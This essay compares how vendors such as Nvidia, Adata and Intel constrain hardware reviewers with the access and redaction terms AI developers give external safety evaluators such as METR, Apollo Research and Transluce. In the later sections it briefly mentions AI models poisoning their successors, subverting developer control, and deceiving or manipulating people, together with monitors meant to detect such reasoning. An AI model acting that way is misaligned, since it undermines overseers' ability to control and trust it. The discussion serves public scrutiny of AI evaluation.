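In June 2018 Nvidia gave reviewers two days to sign a new NDA. The German technology publisher heise refused, published the contract and called it an attack on journalism.

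Heise was used to signing NDAs that covered one product and ended on a fixed date, but this NDA covered Nvidia's confidential information in general. Its obligations lasted five years from each disclosure, and for trade secrets they never ended. It also required the recipient to use confidential information "exclusively in favor of NVIDIA", which Heise took to mean that journalists could write only what suited the company.

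TechPowerUp signed the NDA and thought heise had misread a standard legal phrase. It had seen "in favor of" in many NDAs and had never taken it to mean "favourable". It said that no earlier agreement had stopped it from criticising bad Nvidia products such as the GeForce GTX 480, and that Nvidia did not need a contract to cut off a reviewer because it could just stop sending samples. TechPowerUp needed those samples, which gave it a reason to defend signing, but it was probably right about reviews. In the forum thread *NVIDIA Looks to Gag Journalists with Multi-Year Blanket NDAs*, a reader pointed to a clause that released signatories once information became public, which would cover a card's specifications after launch.

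Heise's objection is stronger for news reporting than for reviews. A journalist who learns about a business plan in confidence may be unable to report it for five years, even if it matters to the public. A reader of TechPowerUp's article worried that Nvidia could prevent awkward stories by briefing every outlet first. Nobody in the dispute showed that Nvidia had done so.

heise online's *Nvidia significantly influences early tests of the GeForce RTX 5060* explains that, because of the refusal, heise and its magazine c't no longer publish tests of GeForce cards before the cards go on sale. They test them later, using cards they have bought or borrowed from board makers.

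### HardOCP and the GeForce Partner Program

The story TechPowerUp's reader had in mind broke in March 2018, three months before the NDA, when Kyle Bennett of the website HardOCP reported on the GeForce Partner Program. Under the program, board makers and PC makers would reserve gaming brands for products with Nvidia chips. Bennett said this would pressure them to turn away from AMD and would reduce buyers' choices. Nvidia answered that partners could sell anyone's products and leave the program at any time, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Accused Of Illegal, Anti-Competitive Tactics With GeForce Partner Program*.

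The programme was a contract with manufacturers and did not regulate reviews, but it shows how hard it was to get evidence from companies that depended on Nvidia. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA's New GPP Program Reportedly Engages in Monopolistic Practices* (2018) quotes Bennett as saying that partners spoke to him anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or suffering retaliation. Bennett disclosed that his investigation began after AMD, the competitor with most to lose, approached him. Readers could therefore allow for AMD's interest, but they could not check what his anonymous sources had told him.

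Nvidia cancelled the programme on 4 May 2018, blaming "rumors, conjecture and mistruths". Smith (2018), in *NVIDIA Terminates GeForce Partner Program*, notes that the company had confirmed few details and thinks outsiders will probably never know its full motives. Asus had already moved its AMD cards to a separate brand, Arez.

### The RTX 5060 previews

Like Brent Justice, other reviewers had an RTX 5060 but no driver for it in May 2025. PC Gamer's *Nvidia RTX 5060 review live* (2025) describes an MSI card that sat on the reviewer's desk for weeks as "a paperweight", although some of the magazine's sister sites had working drivers. TechPowerUp also had cards but could not test them until its staff returned from the Computex fair, according to its *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5060 8 GB Review* (2025). TechPowerUp had signed Nvidia's NDA in 2018, but this evidently did not guarantee it early access.

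The few outlets with an early driver for Nvidia's new card could test only five games, and heise online reports that all five supported multi-frame generation, which adds up to three frames for each one the game draws. Reviewers had to set this feature to its maximum on the new card. They could compare the card only with the RTX 3060 and RTX 2060 Super, which lack the feature. Nvidia ruled out a comparison with the RTX 4060, the card being replaced.

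These conditions can make a modest improvement look enormous. Suppose an old card draws 50 frames per second and a new one draws 70, a lead of 40%. Frame generation takes some of the new card's capacity, so it might then draw only 60. But it displays four frames for every one it draws:

60 × 4 = 240 frames per second

A chart would show the new card as 4.8 times as fast. PC Gamer's later tests of the RTX 5060 in Cyberpunk 2077 show how far the displayed rate can move away from the work the game is doing. The last column divides the displayed rate by the multiplier:

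| Frame generation, at 1440p with upscaling | Frames displayed per second | Frames drawn per second |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 81 | 40.5 |
| Triple | 108 | 36 |
| Quadruple | 138 | 34.5 |

Going from double to quadruple raised the displayed frame rate by 70%, but the game itself drew about 15% fewer frames. The reviewer also saw ugly visual errors and found the game "floaty" to play.

Independent tests later provided the comparison missing from the previews. Burke and Thang (2025), writing for Gamers Nexus, found that the RTX 5060 was between 6% and 27% faster than the RTX 4060, and commonly about 20% faster. It was about 34% to 49% faster than the RTX 3060, which the previews had been allowed to include.

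DriversCloud's *Questions surrounding GeForce RTX 5060 tests* quotes the German magazine GameStar telling its readers that it could not freely choose the cards, games or settings. Disclosing these restrictions was better than hiding them, but it couldn't show readers how the new card compared with an RTX 4060.

Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5060 reviews are reportedly in jeopardy* (2025) suggested before the launch that software problems might be delaying the driver. When journalists asked about the driver at a briefing, Nvidia spokesman Ben Berraondo said the company was concentrating on a good first day for players, with a driver that everyone could download on 19 May. An unfinished driver might have worked properly in only a few games, which could explain the short list of games but not why reviewers were forbidden to mention results from the RTX 4060.

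Nvidia had also been selective about samples a month earlier, when it launched the RTX 5060 Ti with either 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory. According to TechPowerUp, Hardware Unboxed complained that reviewers received only the 16-gigabyte version. The 8-gigabyte version most needed testing, because a card with too little memory can slow down badly in demanding games.

Gamers Nexus made a more serious accusation. According to Hollister, the channel said Nvidia had threatened to cut off its access to Nvidia's cooling and latency experts unless it published comparisons using multi-frame generation. Steve Burke, the channel's editor, said he had recordings of the calls and was prepared to release them. Nvidia did not answer Hollister's questions about the accusation.

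### Review samples that differ from the product on sale

A reviewer who gets a sample on time and on fair terms can still measure performance that buyers don't get by default. In June 2016 TechPowerUp reported that Asus and MSI had sent reviewers GeForce GTX 1080 cards with a faster default setting than the cards sold in shops. Buyers had to change the setting themselves to get the same speed. Tyson (2016), in *Asus admits its GTX 1000 Series review cards use faster defaults*, puts the difference in clock speed at 1 to 1.5%.

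Nobody would notice such a small change while playing. But several companies sell nearly identical cards with the same chip, so a 1% difference can decide which card comes first in a chart. Once one company does this, its competitors have a reason to copy it.

The benchmark scores alone would not have exposed the practice. Tyson's site, HEXUS, had reviewed the Asus card in its faster mode and a shop-bought MSI card in its normal mode, yet the MSI card did not consistently score lower. Comparing the cards' settings with the official specifications clearly revealed the practice, and Asus then admitted it.

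With solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data on flash memory chips, the larger problem was that the product changed after the reviews. Tom's Hardware reviewed Adata's XPG SX8200 Pro in 2018 and long kept it at the top of its list of recommended drives. Adata later replaced both the memory and the controller, the chip that manages it, without changing the product's name or model number. Tom's Hardware's *Not-So-Solid State* compared three versions of the one-terabyte drive:

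| Version and source | Controller speed | Memory interface speed | Copying files, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, received at launch | 650 MHz | 650 MT/s | – |
| New, supplied by Adata on request | 575 MHz | 650 MT/s | 11–12% slower |
| New, bought by Tom's Hardware | 575 MHz | 525 MT/s | 36–41% slower |

Adata's replacement sample was much closer to the original than the drive from the marketplace was. That could be chance, because Adata was shipping several versions, but a reviewer who had relied on the company's sample would have badly underestimated the problem. Even the launch sample's controller ran 25 MHz faster than those in Adata's other capacities and in most competing drives.

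Adata replied that it did not guarantee particular parts, only that every drive would perform to its specification. The specification promised speeds of "up to" 3,500 megabytes per second for reading and 3,000 for writing, which the drive that Tom's Hardware bought could not reach. Adata also said that the original type of memory was hard for any brand to obtain, according to TechPowerUp (2021), which adds that drives with the original controller were still reaching American shops.

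Changing a drive's parts can be legitimate. Samsung put better memory in its 850 EVO and sent the new version to reviewers. Kingston swapped the memory in its V300 without telling anyone, but it seems to have learned from the backlash. Tom's Hardware knows of no later Kingston drive that changed without a new name and product number. Adata could have used a new model number to show buyers that the old reviews no longer applied.

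A reviewer who bought a card from a shop at launch and checked its settings would have caught the 2016 trick. To catch Adata's change, a reviewer would have had to buy and test another drive later, because one bought in 2018 would have had the original parts.

One later purchase may not be enough if a shop's stock is mixed. If a fraction p of the drives on sale have slower parts, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen drives has them is:

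1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30% of drives are slow, a reviewer who buys one has a 30% chance of finding the problem. Buying three raises the chance to 66%, and buying five raises it to 83%. Drives from the same shop often come from the same batch, which lowers these chances, so it is better to buy from several shops.

Owners can help at much lower cost. Tom's Hardware's *Adata Switches to Slower Controller, NAND on SX8200 Pro* describes how Reddit users sent in reports from a program that identifies a drive's parts, which confirmed that newly bought drives had a different controller. A few hundred such reports would give a better picture of what shops were selling than the drives a reviewer could afford to buy. The reviewer still has to measure whether the new parts are slower.

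### The vendor's case

Even the reviewers Nvidia shut out accept that it may choose who receives its cards. In a complaint about the RTX 5060, PC Gamer wrote that the company "owes us nothing". Vendors have limited samples before a launch and must choose among reviewers, and audience size and competence are sensible criteria. Vendors may also fairly point out that a reviewer has missed a useful feature or configured a test badly.

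Embargoes also spare reviewers from racing to publish, and confidentiality makes engineers more willing to explain an unfinished product. TechPowerUp says that private remarks from Nvidia's technical staff help reviewers understand what they are testing. It also argues that demanding praise would be self-defeating because it would destroy the credibility of every launch-day review.

That last argument assumes that a vendor cares more about its long-term reputation than about one launch, but the RTX 5060 previews suggest that this is sometimes not true. A review sample is also more a business expense than a gift. Lal and Franco estimate that thousands of people bought a GeForce RTX card after seeing reviews from their site or Hardware Unboxed, and those sales were worth far more than a single card.

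A vendor's conduct is hardest to defend when it chooses reviewers by their conclusions, or gives them access only if they leave out a comparison that buyers need. The reviews then look independent, but readers don't know which results the vendor has kept out.

### What the reviewers' defences cost

Reviewers have tried several ways to resist this pressure:

| Defence | Main cost | What it protects | Main weakness |
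|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the threat | Risk to remaining access | Freedom to criticise | Needs evidence of a threat |
| Buying at retail | Money and launch-day readers | Choice of tests, and a sample like the buyer's | Too late for the first buyers |
| Borrowing from board makers | Dependence on another company | Early testing | The chip maker can withhold the driver |
| Refusing the terms | Early samples and information | Freedom to report | Other outlets may sign |
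| Support from rivals | Rivals' own standing with the vendor | The reviewer under pressure | Works best for well-known reviewers |

Buying a released product at retail gives reviewers the most independence, and the cost is easy to estimate. Burke and Thang bought two RTX 5060 cards, one for $330 and one for $360, and published their video review on 3 June, fifteen days after the card went on sale. They expect to buy their own Nvidia cards for some time, perhaps permanently. For a well-funded channel, spending $690 is a smaller problem than missing launch day. The money matters more to a site that compares many versions of the same card. TechPowerUp reviewed six versions of the RTX 5060 Ti on one day, and buying six at the list price of $429 would have cost $2,574.

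One advantage of being late was that Burke and Thang could judge the card by the price they had paid, while launch-day reviewers usually have to trust the vendor's suggested price.

Borrowing cards from board makers costs less than buying them and can preserve a launch-day review, so Nvidia's 2020 decision would have done Hardware Unboxed limited practical harm. But board makers depend on the chip maker, and they have their own reasons to make a product look better, as the 2016 cards show. In 2025 MSI lent PC Gamer a card but could not supply the driver. Buying a card early would not have helped either, since the public driver appeared only on launch day. An AI developer has similar control over a model it has not released.

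Refusing the terms works better when many outlets refuse together. Nvidia told heise that "many journalists" had already signed the 2018 agreement, so it could expect plenty of launch-day coverage without heise. If most of the large outlets had refused, Nvidia would have had to change the contract or launch its next card with few reviews. But each outlet gains readers if it signs while the others refuse.

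When Nvidia cut off Hardware Unboxed, rival reviewers supported the channel even though they stood to gain its viewers on launch day, perhaps because they could see that Nvidia might treat them the same way. Their help came within hours and cost Hardware Unboxed nothing, but it depended on Del Rizzo having put his reasons in writing. Lal and Franco say that other outlets have lost access without explanation. A reviewer in that position can report only that a company has stopped answering emails, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary decision to send the samples elsewhere.

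## What access do AI evaluators get, and who controls what they publish?

When a vendor refuses to lend a hardware reviewer a card, the reviewer can wait for launch day and buy one. The closest equivalent for an AI evaluator is paying to use a released model's API. The evaluator then doesn't need the developer to approve its plans or its report, and anyone else with an account can repeat the test.

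An API account gives a tester much less access than owning a graphics card does, and the developer can close the account. Developers often withhold a model's raw reasoning and show customers a summary at most. Customers also can't buy access to unreleased models, training records or information about how the developer's own staff use its models.

These gaps matter because some of the worst risks may arise before a model goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that tries to poison its successor while only the company is using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. An outsider with an API account can't see any of this. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes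 to do more embedded work, but the point about procedures is valid regardless.

### Levels of access

Testers often sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of what the developer normally hides, such as the raw reasoning or a version without the usual safeguards. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and train the model further.

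The level can change the result enormously. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for help with hacking, and succeeds at 40% of the tasks it agrees to try. A tester with black-box access would record a success rate of:

0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

A tester with a version that never refuses would record 40%, assuming the refused tasks are no harder than the others. The earlier figure describes the danger from an ordinary customer, and the 40% describes the danger from someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards. An evaluator with only black-box access might report only the earlier figure.

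White-box access is still mostly limited to developers. OpenAI needed it to retrain gpt-oss for its worst-case tests, and Anthropic needed it to check its models' internal states for signs that they recognised a test. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, anyone with enough computing power can do the same work. This is the closest an AI evaluator can get to the position of a hardware reviewer who owns the graphics card being tested, although the evaluator still learns little about how the developer trained the model.

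These three levels describe only access to the model. Evaluators also need information about the company and enough time to use it, and they may get plenty of one and little of another.

METR relied heavily on documents when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also used material it had received for an earlier review. This included five passages missing from the public version of the report it was reviewing then, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

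METR used this access to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the evidence in the report did not establish the conclusion that the risk was very low. It found that a survey of model use inside the company had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but partly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

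Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one that anticipated the corrections. METR recommends the original review. Publishing a review of the first version is good practice, because otherwise a developer could revise a weak report after reading the criticism and leave the public with only a review of the better one.

### Four companies and a silent exit

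In early 2026 METR tried a broader kind of assessment, covering several companies at once. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which it published in May, describes the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
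2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date.

The companies could comment on the draft but had no right to approve the final text. METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. This improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

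However, any company could leave without the public finding out, as long as it had not yet approved non-public information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies started besides the four that finished. METR does not suggest that any did, but because a company could have left unnoticed, readers can infer less from the list of participants.

A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies have a serious problem. Half of those leave when they learn that METR has found it, and all the other companies stay. The public reports then cover 15 companies with a serious problem and 70 without one:

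15 ÷ (15 + 70) = 18%

Even if every published report were accurate, readers would think serious problems were little more than half as common as they were. Chatbot Arena had a similar weakness when it let developers test models privately and publish only the score they liked best. A hardware vendor that withholds a sample still can't withdraw a card from a test once a reviewer has bought it.

The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

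METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions. That need was one reason for the silent exit and for METR's relatively high bar for challenging redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety.

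Avoiding comparisons is a bigger concession than leaving out a weak and marginal claim, which is ordinary editing, because comparing products is most of what a hardware reviewer does. A company has less reason to improve its safeguards if nobody can tell they are worse than a competitor's. METR stands by its conclusions, and few evaluators have described their compromises so frankly. One reader commented below the summary that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. Reviewers of graphics cards have the same problem with Nvidia, but they can still publish without its help.

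### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work.

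Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A developer without a veto may therefore still be able to remove the evidence for a conclusion.

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

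The missing evidence matters more here than it would in a test with a clear result, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Without seeing the evidence, readers can't check whether they would agree with the interpretation METR reports.

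METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The access also made possible a second document, which METR published the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

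*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but one that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

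Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. No API customer could have discovered either fact. Anthropic also let METR publish a correction that made the company's own report look less informative, so the redaction right did not keep out every embarrassing finding.

### Four evaluators at OpenAI

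OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. Their assignments differ considerably.

Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will examine training, testing and internal use. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, is checking whether OpenAI's own tests would catch problems such as deception and manipulation. METR's first job concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample the run's records. It also has a preliminary agreement to retest OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

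Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, though it also plans to publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks much like contract work. That seems fair, since the findings are primarily for OpenAI's staff. The work may well make models safer, but counting it as an independent check on the company would be misleading.

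Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. This table compares them with Apollo's terms and with METR's at Anthropic:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | Six | A team whose members OpenAI must approve |
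| Models and records | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected released and unreleased models, training records and monitoring data, as announced | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests and records |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
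| Ban on publishing about internal-only models | None known | None known | Yes |
| Disclosure of refused requests | May disclose redactions and whether they mattered | May explain its conditions and limits | Will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined |
| Route for disputes | None known | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a board committee |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI pays for the computing power, but Transluce takes no fee.

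The restriction on internal-only models is the most serious in the table. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only inside the company, but it can publish results only about released models. This hides from the public much of what an API customer couldn't examine. The public still benefits from Transluce's access to OpenAI's internal tests and to the raw reasoning of released models.

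Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which hears disputes. So at least one group outside the company's management will see the evidence. This arrangement has no equivalent in hardware reviewing, and it is a sensible way to handle findings that are too sensitive to publish. But the committee belongs to the foundation's board, so outsiders have to trust that it will act on what it reads.

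Apollo is under an unusual restriction. It can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an engineer may misremember something or describe a plan that the company later dropped, and a formal confirmation is more reliable than a casual remark. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an awkward remark out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo finds other evidence. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

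These conversations are also less useful if employees don't feel free to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, after the company dismissed them from its safety staff. They argued that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outsiders as they had before. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in an investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter gives only one side of a disputed event, but the concern is relevant to any embedded evaluator, whose access is much less useful if employees avoid difficult subjects.

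### Apollo says its access has shrunk

Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the pilot's scope less than three weeks after it began. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training." EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo considers this scope too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo had said earlier that even the original terms fell short of its standards.

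Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access that OpenAI had intended to give. He also said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while talks were continuing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a memo from Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group. Nightingale thinks OpenAI is offering less access than it announced, and that the announcement already fell short of Altman's promise.

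Nobody outside the talks can fully settle this, but the announcement gives some support to Apollo. OpenAI had promised access in the first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with monitoring systems and other records. "Selected" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, and "initial access" may mean that more will follow, but it is hard to read that promise as covering only one part of one model's training.

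The difference is important because of what Apollo set out to check. It planned to test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion in use inside the company.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Records from one part of training could help with the first claim but would reveal almost nothing about the third, which concerns what models did later in real work.

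Reading more records from the same stage of training would not solve this. Suppose Apollo reads 10,000 randomly chosen records from one stage and finds no attempt at subversion. If the true rate in that stage were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. Apollo could then be fairly confident that the rate in that stage was below 3 in 10,000, but it could not infer the rate in any other stage.

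The RTX 5060 previews had the same weakness, but hardware reviewers could test whatever they liked once the public driver appeared. Apollo can't expect OpenAI to release the rest of its training records later.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious people, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show outsiders this information and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

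Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident, and a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several leading developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, thieves stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information. It still called both incidents near misses and then spent more on security.

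On-site work reduces this danger because the secrets can stay on the developer's machines. That is a practical reason to embed evaluators, and it weakens the security argument for refusing them access, but it doesn't settle how much they may publish.

Anthropic's reason for its November redactions is harder to assess. If the redacted evidence would help competitors build more powerful models sooner, publishing it might make the world less safe. But the evidence is also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have a reason to hide it even if it posed no danger. The public can't tell which reason applied to each redaction. METR saw the evidence and could in principle say which redactions it thought were justified on safety grounds, which would be more useful than a general statement of Anthropic's motives.

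This conflict is much sharper than in hardware reviewing. A reviewer can measure frame rates without knowing Nvidia's chip design secrets, but the evidence in a safety assessment is often secret. For example, an evaluator who wants to show how fast a company's research is advancing may need to cite the figures its competitors would most like to see.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should still publish as much of the evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says the methods for judging whether people might lose control of AI are too new for the public to rely on experts' verdicts. Cotra adds that published evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators themselves, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. By this standard the November assessment is disappointing,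 even though METR's access was exceptionally good.

Some critics think that better terms would not be enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, social ties with AI companies' employees, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. The point about authority weakens Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank can't remove its regulator. Still, METR's criticisms of two Anthropic risk reports show that an evaluator can inform the public without a regulator's power to impose penalties, at least while Anthropic continues to give it access.

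Mowshowitz takes a milder view of the OpenAI pilots, crediting OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners for useful investigations. But he says the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment, and he notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned its promises under a White House accord but left out Altman's stronger pledge. He thinks the best outcome would be for OpenAI to use the pilots as a step towards the access Altman described. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not finalised the details.

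Wider access alone would not make an assessment reliable. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Repeating a test is especially difficult here because usually no second team has the same access. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to Hugging Face. If Anthropic gave two of these organizations the same question and records, readers could see whether the two reached the same answer.

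### More than an embargo

Some terms of these agreements resemble those that hardware reviewers work under. METR's one-week draft let the companies correct mistakes, much as reviewers raise faults with a manufacturer before an embargo lifts. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include responsible disclosure periods, which in computer security give a company time to fix a weakness before the public learns of it. Such a delay is like an embargo if it has a fixed end, but it may be easier to justify because it can prevent harm as well as help with a product launch.

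The ban on publishing about internal-only models goes further. If OpenAI later released such a model, Transluce could presumably test the released version and publish the results, so the ban would have worked like an embargo. But if a company uses a model internally for months and never releases it, the ban has no end date, and a dangerous model might never appear in a public report.

A redaction right goes further still because it affects a report's content, not just its timing. The closest hardware parallel is the long-lasting confidentiality agreement that heise refused to sign in 2018. Even under that agreement, TechPowerUp could publish any frame rate it measured once the embargo ended. A reviewer would have little credibility left if a vendor could delete individual results from a chart.

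Apollo's terms include a useful rule that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule would be hard to enforce, because many unfavourable findings rest on confidential material and a company could usually find another reason to remove them. A stronger rule would make the company explain each redaction to someone who can see the text and reject the redaction. Transluce can take redaction disputes to the board committee, which is a step in that direction.

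### What evaluators gain by publishing their own restrictions

Apollo says that "meta-transparency", its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, is an essential part of the pilot. When the evaluator cannot publish a fact, it can still say that something is missing and how much this matters.

Suppose developers have removed important evidence from 20 out of 100 reports. If evaluators may not mention redactions, readers have to allow for a 20% chance that any given report is missing something important. If evaluators always disclose such removals, readers know which 20 to treat with caution and can trust the other 80 more. The right to disclose removals therefore also helps developers that removed nothing important, because readers no longer suspect them as much as those that did.

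This works only if evaluators use the right consistently. If they mention just half of the important removals, 90 reports carry no warning, and 10 of those are missing something:

10 ÷ 90 = 11%

The absence of a warning is then much less reassuring. METR's policy in the Frontier Risk Report carries this risk because METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant. A fixed rule would be better, such as stating the number of redactions and the subject of each, even for redactions the evaluator thinks are unimportant.

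The right also exposes a company to public pressure over its restrictions. Nvidia reversed its decision about Hardware Unboxed within a day because the channel could publish the email. Meinke's complaint has put similar pressure on OpenAI, and Apollo could make it without leaking a document or waiting for its final report. Chen's irritated reply suggests that OpenAI noticed. It is not yet clear whether Apollo will get more access as a result.

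Disclosing refused requests may be even more important than disclosing redactions. An evaluator can take redacted evidence into account because it has seen it, but it never sees the evidence a company refuses to provide and may not know what it has missed. Transluce promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's answers, and to explain how they affected its conclusions. This is the strongest disclosure term in these agreements, and it would also let readers see whether Transluce had asked for enough.

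A list of restrictions doesn't give readers the missing evidence. Readers of the restricted RTX 5060 previews could at least turn to independent tests once the card was on sale. Readers of METR's November assessment know that Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, but they have no comparable source to turn to.

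## Who paid for hardware reviews, and what did each source of money do?

A reviewer who buys a graphics card instead of borrowing one depends less on the vendor, but has to get the money from somewhere. Staff and test machines cost far more than the cards. Reviewers have drawn on several kinds of income, and each gives someone a way to put pressure on them:

| Source of money | Who can stop paying | What the reviewer gains by doing |
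|---|---|---|
| Tests commissioned by a vendor | The vendor | Producing results the vendor can advertise |
| Licences and consulting | The vendor | Keeping the test acceptable to vendors |
| Advertising | The vendor | Recommending advertisers' products |
| Video sponsorship | The sponsor, before the next video | Drawing a large audience without embarrassing the sponsor |
| Sales commissions | The shop | Persuading readers to buy something, preferably expensive |
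| Reader payments and merchandise | Each reader | Pleasing loyal readers |

### The tests Intel paid for

In October 2018 Intel was about to release the Core i9-9900K, a fast processor for gaming PCs. It paid a testing firm, Principled Technologies, to compare the chip with seven others in 19 games. The firm published its results on 8 October, while Intel was taking advance orders, but reviewers under embargo could not publish theirs until 19 October. The website PCGamesN reported that Intel's chip was up to 50% faster than AMD's Ryzen 7 2700X.

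Hardware Unboxed thought the figures looked wrong. TechSpot's *Commissioning Misleading Core i9-9900K Benchmarks* explains how the channel checked them without breaking the embargo. The paid report also covered an older Intel chip, the Core i7-8700K, so the channel tested that chip against the 2700X in three of the games. Intel's lead was much smaller than in the paid tests.

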